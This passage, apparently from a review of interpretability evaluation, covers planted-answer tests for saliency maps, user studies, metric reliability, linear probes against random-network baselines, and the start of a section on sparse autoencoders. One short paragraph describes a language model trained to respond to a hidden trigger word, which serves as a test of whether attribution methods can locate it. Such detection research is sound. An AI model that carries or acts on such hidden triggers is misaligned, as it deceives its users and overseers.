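They compared the maps from 15 methods with this ideal, using SSIM on 190 images. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored only 0.06 and 0.08. A map of random noise scored almost zero. On a more lenient standard, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and one of the SmoothGrad variants scored highest. The lenient standard weights the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background, so it partly compares each method with itself, and a method that only traced the bamboo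 would probably do well on it.

For another data bug, they flipped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared an image's map from a network trained on the wrong label with its map from one trained on the right label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps would not help anyone find the labelling errors. However, as in the 2018 label test, even a correct map might not differ between the two networks, because a network may use the same features to recognise an image and to memorise it.

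The last bug was a mismatch between the model and its input. The experimenters gave pictures of clothes to a network trained only on handwritten digits. Its gradient maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70 with those from a network trained on clothes, but the rank correlation was about zero. The two networks' maps look alike to a viewer but rank the importance of pixels differently.

### Labels decided by a coin toss

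In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) disputed the planted answer in the sky-and-bamboo test. They trained a model on the same data and found that it did well both on the backgrounds alone and on the animals alone, so a map that highlighted the dog may have been correct. Cutting the dog out doesn't show which part of the image the network used either, because the network could recognise the dog-shaped hole.

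They made every feature except the planted one useless for predicting the label. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and kept each label with probability $r$, flipping it otherwise. A classifier that ignores the planted feature then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. With $r=0.5$, the labels are random. They then altered the images with positive labels, for instance by adding a watermark, and left the others unchanged. A network that scores 95% on 200 test images must be using the alteration, since the probability of doing so by luck is less than one in $10^{40}$.

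They measured the share of the total attribution that falls inside the altered region $R$:

$$\text{share}(R)=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|a_i|}{\sum_i|a_i|}.$$

A correct map should score close to 100% however small the region is, while a random map scores about the region's share of the image. The region has to cover every place where an alteration could appear, because a network can also use the alteration's absence. For example, if only positive images have a watermark, an unmarked corner is evidence for the negative class.

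Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on images with five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noise. About 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five methods tested (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which hides parts of an image and fits a linear model to the results) consistently put close to 100% of its attribution in the altered region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in a region that covered 40% of the image, which is about half of the possible improvement over chance. Its success depended heavily on the kind of alteration, and the maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

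As a network learns to use the alteration, its maps should shift towards the altered region. Only SHAP with watermarks showed this shift clearly. In another 120 runs, Zhou and colleagues raised $r$ so that the birds themselves became informative again. Under the game-theory rule behind SHAP, at least $1.5-r$ of a perfect classifier's credit should then go to the altered region, which is 80% for $r=0.7$. Many maps fell outside the permitted range. SHAP followed the expected trend for watermarks but not for the other alterations.

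They also tested attention weights, which some language networks use to combine the words of a text and which some researchers read as importance scores. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network passed 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using these articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words, so someone reading the weights would not have found the cue. One possible reason is that this network mixes each word's representation with its neighbours' before it applies attention, so the representation of "beer" may include information from the "the" before it.

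Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, did much better. In nearly every setting they picked out the articles almost perfectly. But they sometimes selected uninformative articles when only half of each review had informative ones.

### Cues that the user does not expect

The experimenter knows where the planted cue is, but someone checking a real model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined this difference with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class, $j$. Before testing any explanation, they measured how far each network relied on the cue, by adding it to images that the network had not assigned to class $j$:

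$$\text{spurious score}=\Pr\big[f(x\text{ with cue})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\ne j\big].$$

A network counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. A high score shows that the cue changes the prediction, which answers part of the objection to the 2020 test, but it does not show that the network ignores everything else.

The table gives the SSIM between each method's maps of tagged images and an ideal map in which only the tag matters. A sound method should score high for the spurious network and low for the normal one.

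| Method | Hand X-rays, spurious network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlight the tag when the network uses it, and guided backpropagation, which did badly in 2018, does this best. But they also highlight the tag when the network doesn't use it. On the dog images, the gradient maps point to the tag slightly more for the normal network than for the spurious one. Only the negative control reveals this fault, so a positive control alone would have missed it. With the blurred background, all the methods perform poorly even when the experimenters know what to look for.

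Adebayo and colleagues imitated a user who doesn't know about the cue by comparing the two networks' maps of clean images. They concluded that none of the methods would reliably alert such a user to the tag or the stripes. The figures support this for guided backpropagation, whose maps from the two networks had an SSIM of 0.64 to 0.75. Maps from the other three methods differed more, with an SSIM of only 0.32 to 0.42. But maps from two normal networks trained separately might differ as much, and the published table has no such comparison. Even a perfectly faithful map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing maps for images that contain the suspected cue, but users can only do this if they already suspect one.

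They also tried two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects a class. It detected the tag and the stripes when the experimenters tested for them, with few false alarms, but it missed the blur. When the planted cue was not on the list of concepts, the results for the listed concepts did not differ significantly between the spurious and normal networks. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction. With a spurious network, more of the top-ranked images contained the cue, but again only if the user started from an image that contained it.

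*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some types of explanation may be effective. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on unknown cues.

### What users relied on

A method can highlight the right region and still not help anyone, so both studies also tested the methods with people. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, a model's predictions and saliency maps from one of three methods, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

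Participants firmly rejected the models with mislabelled training data, randomised top layers or unfamiliar dog breeds, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. The model that relied on the background tested the maps more directly. Its median rating was 2 with gradient or SmoothGrad maps, compared with 4 for a sound model. With integrated gradients, both models had a median rating of 3. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended the model. The result may depend on the task, because most people can recognise a dog, and it is unclear what they would do if they couldn't check the predictions.

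The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. One group was told about possible spurious signals, and the other was not. Some participants saw only predictions. The median ratings were as follows.

| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, spurious model | Informed, normal model | Informed, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
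| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the informed users of TCAV rejected the spurious model. The medians can also be read slightly differently. With both SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median rating was one point lower for the spurious model than for the normal one, whether or not users were informed. Informed TCAV users gave the spurious model a median rating of 2 because they were also more doubtful about the normal model than uninformed users were. The explanations therefore had some effect, but too little for most users to reject a defective model.

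Earlier user studies found similarly modest benefits. In one by Alqaraawi and others, LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output on new images. In a larger study by Nguyen and others, attribution maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

### Testing the metrics that score the maps

Planted answers are available only for models built to contain them. To score maps of ordinary networks, researchers use metrics, most of which work like Binder and colleagues' occlusion test: they delete pixels in the order of the map's ranking and measure how far the model's confidence falls. For an image $x^{(0)}$, with $x^{(k)}$ the same image after $k$ deletions, a common version averages the fall over $L$ steps and over all images:

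$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big)\Big\rangle.$$

Deletion can mislead when features substitute for each other. Zhou and colleagues point out that if either of two features is enough for the prediction, removing the first one does not change the prediction, so the metric scores that feature as useless.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined whether metrics for scoring attribution methods at least agree with one another. They used one network, which was 86% accurate on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They scored four attribution methods and an edge detector by deleting the most relevant pixels first, by deleting the least relevant first, and by correlating each pixel's relevance with the effect of changing that pixel alone.

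The ranking reversed when the order of deletion did. Gradient × input and SHAP did best when the most relevant pixels were deleted first. The edge detector was among the best when the least relevant pixels were deleted first, a test in which the output should stay nearly unchanged for as long as possible if the map is good. It does well because it gives low scores to large areas of even colour, which the network doesn't need. Since the edge detector doesn't use the model, a metric that rates its map above maps made with the model has failed a negative control.

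Tomsett and colleagues measured how consistently each metric ranked the attribution methods across images, using Krippendorff's $\alpha=1-D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the metric ranks the methods identically on every image, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. Scores from the single-pixel metric also correlated only weakly with scores from deleting the most relevant pixels first, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.34 depending on the attribution method. Replacing deleted pixels with random colours instead of the average colour could also change the ranking.

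Their paper presents these results as an illustration from one model and one task. Even perfect agreement would not show that the metrics are valid, since they could all be measuring how much a map resembles an outline.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) introduced MetaQuantus, which produced the reliability scores for the repaired randomisation tests, in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. It adds noise to the image or the network's parameters, and counts the noise as minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it changes. A metric's final score is the average of four numbers from 0 to 1. Two measure whether the metric's values stay similar after minor noise and change after disruptive noise. The other two measure whether the metric ranks attribution methods in the same order after minor noise and gives worse scores after disruptive noise.

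On ImageNet, none of the ten metrics reached a score of 1. Pixel-flipping, a deletion metric, and the parameter randomisation test scored highest, at about 0.70. Faithfulness correlation, which also changes pixels, scored lowest, at 0.48. After minor noise, only 33% to 34% of the attribution methods kept their rank under this metric, about the same as the 33% expected from shuffling the three methods at random.

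The score for similarity after minor noise is an average p-value, and p-values average about 0.5 when two sets of values differ only by random noise. Even a good metric may therefore be unable to score much above 0.875 overall. It is also unclear whether every metric should give a worse score after disruption. One of the ten metrics measures only how widely a map spreads its scores, and a map of a disrupted network could well be compact.

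The pointing game counts an attribution map as correct if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside the object's outline. Adding disruptive noise to the model's parameters worsened the score in fewer than 3% of cases. Hedström and colleagues suggest that when the object fills much of the picture, almost any map scores well. Planted-answer tests have the same problem, so Zhou and colleagues compared each map's score with the size of the altered region.

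Planted answers can also be used to calibrate metrics. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) proposes tests that track how explanations change along a known trend, and compares the results with those for a model with a planted spurious correlation. A smoothed form of integrated gradients scored better than the ordinary form on both the trend tests and the planted correlation.

### How far planted answers carry over

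The main objection to planted answers is that the model may not use the cue as intended, or may be too artificial to tell us much about real models. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that such evaluations might not transfer to real-world use. Tomsett and colleagues tried rule-generated images with known answers before turning to reliability, but they could obtain the answers only for very simple models, and the results did not match those for more complex ones.

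*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution methods on small networks whose parameters are set by hand so that each network carries out one known rule, such as a weighted sum or a logical OR. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data to show how much the handmade construction affects the results. For the OR rule, the error of gradient × input was 3.29 on the handmade network and 0.07 on the trained one. For a rule in which one feature cancels another, the error of integrated gradients was 0.18 on the handmade network and 0.06 on the trained one. Lee and colleagues think the errors differ for the cancellation rule because the handmade network switches off a single ReLU, which blocks the gradient, while a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units.

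They argue that handmade networks are still the only way to guarantee that the expected answer is right. The tests also revealed that Captum, a popular software library, applied a normalisation step of DeepLIFT in the wrong place, which no theory of attribution would have predicted. Correcting this reduced the error on one test from 62.9 to zero.

One set of tests on trained networks used shapes on textured backgrounds that gave no clue to the class. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT put 94% to 96% of their attribution inside the shape for a convolutional network, but only 68% to 71% for a vision transformer. The transformer may have used the background more, or the methods may suit it less, and this test can't distinguish the two. When the background did predict the class, the share inside the shape fell to 50% to 53% for the convolutional network, so the attribution maps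 respond to what the network has learned.

A test on text used Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, trained to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Deleting one word at a time assigned all the attribution to the trigger. A method that samples many combinations of words assigned it 67%, LIME 37% and integrated gradients 4%. In another version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably, no method assigned it more than 8%. If a model doesn't use the trigger consistently, low scores are weak evidence about the methods.

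Benchmarks from 2026 handle the problem in different ways. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of shape on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes, reasonably assuming that a network won't rely on a background that predicts nothing. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates tables of 20 features, most of them noise, and calculates the correct attribution from the formula that produced the labels. Because the trained network may have learned a different formula, the benchmark uses only the rows that the network classifies correctly, about 921 of 1,000 in the simplest case. This reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

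Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take the answer from the model instead of the data. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds with removable parts, and extend the idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series. The correct importance of a part $S_j$ is the change in the output when the experimenter removes it:

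$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j).$$

Because the pictures are synthetic, a bird can be shown without wings and without a hole or smudge that could confuse the network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine widely used methods and found "significant limitations". Their standard remains correct even if the network has learned the wrong cue, but it works by deletion, so it has the same weakness as other deletion methods when one part can substitute for another. If a network recognises a species from either its beak or its wings, removing one part at a time changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. A method that credited both would then score lower, even though its answer is sensible.

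## Linear probes compared with probes on random networks

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for an ordinary network in advance. Linear probes seem to avoid this problem, because researchers train and score them on labelled examples. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from a network's activations. To find out whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs, for example, a researcher runs labelled sentences through it and records the activations $h$ for each word. The model's own parameters stay fixed. Training adjusts only the probe's weights $A$ and biases $b$ in

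$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b),$$

where softmax turns the scores for the possible labels into probabilities. The researcher then counts how often the most probable label is right in new sentences. For a quantity such as latitude, the usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variance that the probe predicts. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

A high probe score shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the label, and there are three possible reasons. The network may have computed the property. The property may already have been easy to read from the input, and the network only preserved it. Or the probe may have learned to do the task from its own training data. For example, if the activations identify a word as "table", a probe can memorise that "table" is a noun, even if the network does not represent nouns as a category.

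### Early comparisons with untrained networks

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) trained probes on LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time. Some of the LSTMs had been trained to translate or to predict the next word, and one kept its random initial parameters. The probes predicted each word's part of speech (45 labels) and its supertag, a more detailed description of its grammatical role (1,327 labels). Probe accuracy on the untrained network was within 3 percentage points of the best trained network for part of speech and within 8 for supertags.

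The gap widened when Zhang and Bowman gave the probes only 1% of the labelled sentences. Probes on the untrained network did worse than those on every trained one, and worse than a rule that gives each word its most common label. They suspected that a probe with plenty of data memorises which labels go with which combinations of neighbouring words. To check, they trained probes to name a nearby word from a single word's activations, and these did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. Training had therefore produced something more general than a record of the words, though this was barely visible in the accuracy with full data.

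*No Training Required* (2019) used a different baseline, passing trained word vectors through a random sentence encoder. This also gave surprisingly good results on sentence classification. Because the word vectors are still trained, comparing a trained encoder with this baseline measures only what training the encoder adds.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomised the labels instead of the network. In a control task, each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "table" might always count as an adverb. These labels say nothing about grammar. A probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

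$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The table gives their results for parts of speech, in per cent.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
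| Much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scores highest on the real task, at 97.3%, but it learns arbitrary labels almost as well, so its score is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer lowers its real-task accuracy by a tenth of a point and makes memorising much harder.

Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, and barely more accurate than on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors (96.3%). But the probe's selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on grammatical information.

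*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its own probe reached 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's layer results support the 2022 objection that selectivity depends on the network as well as the probe, since the same linear probe had different selectivity on different activations.

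Another proposal, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), was to replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule requires more bits, even if it ends up just as accurate as one that doesn't.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the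 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a success above a failure.

### A significance test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after the 2009 brain scan, turns the comparison with random networks into a general hypothesis test. The researcher applies a method to the trained network and gets a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as a probe's accuracy. They then apply the same method to $B$ randomised networks, which give the scores $T_1,\dots,T_B$. The p-value is

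$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of }T_b\text{ at least as good as }T_{\text{obs}}}{B+1}.$$

If none of 20 random networks scores at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three do, it is 4/21, or about 0.19. The numerator and denominator both include the trained network itself. If training made no difference, each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to score highest, so the trained one would come top by chance one time in 21.

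The test is valid for any $B$, but a small $B$ limits how low the p-value can go. With 100 random networks the minimum is about 0.0099, which can be too high when researchers correct for testing many layers. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, so the strictest common correction would require a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, and therefore at least 239 random networks. The paper's claim that no dead salmons can remain when the null model is a fully randomised network is too strong, because a test at the 5% level can still give a false positive in up to one in 20 cases where the null hypothesis is true.

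The paper runs the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks in each.

**Sentiment.** The experimenters averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe to tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones. Probes on every layer did much better than chance, but at no layer was their accuracy significantly different from that of probes on the random networks. At the usual 5% level, this means that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one at each layer. BERT's advantage over the random average did grow in the later layers. Random networks probably do well because their activations still depend on the words of the review.

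To predict parts of speech, the probes used BERT's activations for single words in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, the only ones where it was significantly higher than on the random networks.

Probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For the random baseline, the experimenters kept the model's trained embeddings, the lists of numbers it looks up for each piece of text before further processing, and randomised the layers above. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The paper describes the trained network's improvement over the baseline as slight, although its final layers scored about 25 standard deviations higher. A small gain can be many standard deviations if the random networks' scores hardly differ from one another.

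The paper cautions that the layers of BERT that failed the test may still contain information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the embeddings and survives passing through random layers. A failed test means that the experiment did not show that training added anything a linear probe can read. The paper therefore recommends reporting both the trained network's raw accuracy and how far it exceeds the accuracy of the random networks.

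### What the words already give away

Larger models score higher on places, but their scores also need a baseline. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. On the same collection of places, now with 39,585 names, averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59. Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, reached about 0.87.

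Most of Llama's advantage came from putting places in the right country. Predicting the average position of each place's country reaches 0.96. Within countries, Llama's predicted and true latitudes correlated at only 0.35, though this was higher than the 0.06 for one set of word vectors. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, the predictions for that continent were worse than using the average position of its places, whichever representation the probe used. These results don't rule out an internal map, as Barenholtz says, but a high $R^2$ on countries the probe was trained on is weak evidence for one.

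Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each probe score between two limits. The floor is what a simple description of the input can predict, and the ceiling is what the full input can. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

$$U=\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

For places around the world, counting short letter sequences in the names gives a floor of 0.61. The best published Llama-2 score, 0.91, covers 77% of the gap between that floor and a ceiling of 1 (0.30/0.39). For places in New York City, the floor is 0.33 and the published scores run from 0.22 to 0.36, so we can't tell from them whether the probe is picking up a map of the city or just borough names and street numbers.

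Other published probes also differ in how far they outperform classifiers that see only text. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier that saw only the conversation's text reached 92% to 98%. A probe trained to recognise true statements about which number is larger was 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. A text classifier trained and tested on the same two sets did no better than chance, so wording can't explain the probe's accuracy. Garg's floors depend on how the researcher describes the input, and a better text classifier could raise them.

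### Choosing a null model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report which null model they used. The table gives the conclusion that each one supports.

| Null model | What a better score on the real data or network shows |
|---|---|
| Whole network randomised | Training contributed something |
| Trained embeddings, random layers above | Training the layers added something to the embeddings |
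| One block randomised | The score depends on what that block learned |
| Activations rotated at random | The result depends on particular axes, such as single neurons |
| Labels shuffled | The activations and the labels are related |

Rotation is the wrong null model for a linear probe's accuracy. If $Q$ is a rotation and $w$ the probe's weights, then

$$(Qw)^\top(Qh)=w^\top h,$$

so a probe retrained on rotated activations can do exactly as well as before. All $B$ null scores would tie with the real one, and the p-value would be 1 however much the network had learned. For a claim that one particular neuron represents sentiment, however, rotation is a sensible test, because it mixes that neuron with the others.

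Shuffling the labels often makes the test too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physical equations and looks for quantities that vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling destroys this smoothness, so every quantity passed by a wide margin. The paper instead compared each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations, and required a score above the 95th percentile of their scores.

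But how strict a control is depends on which alternative explanation it leaves open. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), shuffled labels were the stricter control. The study fits directions in a model's activations to a cue and then intervenes along them. Comparing against a random direction with typical statistical properties tests whether any ordinary direction would have the same effect. Shuffling the labels and refitting tests whether the fitting procedure would produce the effect without the cue.

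*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) compares fully random networks with networks randomized except for their trained embeddings. It also disturbs the words around the one being probed. This affected the random networks differently from the trained ones, which accuracy on intact sentences would not have shown. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), a study of brain scans, adds a control without a network, in which the probe's input is the scan itself, shrunk to 1,728 values.

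A trained model needs to be compared with more than one random network. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tests six models of electrical brain activity, and three of them identified sleep stages no better than their untrained versions. But two random versions of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115, so using only one could hide a modest benefit of training or make one appear where there is none. The comparison can also clearly favour the trained model. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.793 for a trained model on one dataset, against 0.687 to 0.696 for three random versions.

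### Four kinds of failure

Beating a random network is, by the paper's own account, a very low bar. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats an explanation as a simplified model that has to predict the answers to questions about the network. Let $q(\mathfrak C)$ be the true answer to question $q$ about network $\mathfrak C$, and $S_e(q)$ the answer that explanation $e$ predicts. The explanation's average error is

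$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak C),S_e(q))\big],$$

where $\mu$ says how often each question comes up and $D$ measures how wrong an answer is. For a linear probe, the candidate explanations are linear functions of the activations, the questions are which label goes with which activations, and $D$ is the classification error. An explanation can then fail in four ways.

*Estimation error* comes from having too little data. A probe fitted to a few hundred sentences may differ from one fitted to unlimited sentences. More data reduces this error, and repeated sampling shows how large it is.

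*Misspecification* means that none of the candidates fits well. Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, shows how this can mislead. In Garg's comparison, a linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty reached 74% accuracy, below the 80% achievable by knowing who had placed each disc. A linear probe reached 99% when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty". The first probe did worse because its labels did not match the way the network stored the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise warns that a linear probe can fail on a property that a non-linear probe recovers.

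*Non-identifiability* means that incompatible explanations fit the same data equally well. In the statements comparing two numbers, truth follows from the wording, so a probe can get the same score whether it detects truth or wording. Testing on translations can show which one it detects, but collecting more of the same statements can't. The paper's worked example is a network with two redundant pathways.

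The fourth failure is claiming more than the result supports. Probe accuracy shows that a property can be read from a network's activations, but researchers often want to say that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models encode linguistic properties they don't need for their task. In artificial tasks, probes even detected properties that occurred in the data as random noise. A probe can pass the random-network test even if the network doesn't use the property, because training may well have made the property easier to read. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output responds.

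### Other views of the problem

The paper attributes most of these problems to non-identifiability. It also discusses five alternative positions, one of which is that each method simply needs fixing. In response, it argues that the successful fixes, such as smaller probes and random baselines, are already statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. This is fair for probes, but it doesn't show that a single framework would have produced the fixes sooner.

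Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, which interpretability should find. The paper doesn't deny this, but says realists still need evidence that identifies that algorithm. Another answer is to prefer the simplest explanation. The paper accepts this in part, but this doesn't help when two explanations are equally simple, as with the redundant pathways.

Some statisticians would treat explanations as descriptive summaries, without causal claims. This is enough for most probing results, since a probe's accuracy is a description, but claiming that some component carries out a step of the computation requires more than a description.

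Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps with a concrete task. The paper objects that testing usefulness without a null model can also produce spurious findings, or "dead salmons". This objection is weaker when the task is prediction. A probe that reliably detects abusive messages in new data is useful even if a probe on a random network would detect them equally well, although the random network, which needs no training, would then have been enough. The paper exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them, and studies of what people understand from an explanation.

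## Sparse autoencoders compared with random baselines

A linear probe can find only properties that a researcher has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that splits a language model's activations into simpler parts without using labels. Researchers hope that each part corresponds to one concept, including concepts nobody thought to look for. But they have no list of the right parts to check the results against, so they judge SAEs by indirect scores. Researchers have tested those scores with null models, which they built by randomising either the language model or pieces of the SAE.

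### How an SAE works

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model has more concepts to represent than units. It represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and the overlaps between directions cause little interference because only a few concepts are present at a time.

An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction $d_j$ for each number that isn't zero:

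$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=\sum_j z_j\,d_j+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU that sets many values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and a latent is active on an input when its value is above zero. In the original design, training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j,$$

averaged over many inputs. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

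Suppose that $x=(3,4)$. An SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct it exactly from two latents with values 3 and 4, at a penalty of $7\lambda$. An SAE that also has the direction (0.6, 0.8) needs only one latent with a value of 5, at a penalty of $5\lambda$. If this combination of activations is common, training will tend to produce a direction for it. Researchers hope that the combinations that get their own directions are also meaningful.

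Later designs control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller SAEs, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own.

### How researchers score SAEs

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combined eight scores into a test suite and compared more than 200 SAEs. The comparisons with random baselines mostly use four kinds of score.

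Explained variance, which is $R^2$ applied to the activations, measures reconstruction.

An automated interpretability score measures how well a short description predicts when a latent is active. One language model reads passages on which the latent is active and writes a description, such as "sentiment terms". Another model uses the description to predict where the latent will be active in other passages. In the detection version, it judges whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In the fuzzing version, it judges whether the highlighted words are the ones on which the latent is active.

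Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a known concept, such as the language of a text, from only a few latents. It uses the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept. With $k=1$, a high score means that a single latent tracks the concept fairly well.

The RAVEL test of causal editing changes latents and measures the effect on the model's answers. To make the model place Paris in Japan, the experimenter copies some of the latents for "Tokyo" into the SAE's representation of "Paris". An automatic search, trained on 7,000 examples in SAEBench, chooses which latents to copy. The score is the average of cause (how often the country changes) and isolation (how often other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris, stay the same). An edit that did nothing would score close to 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, for an average of about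 0.5.

### Randomising the language model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model.

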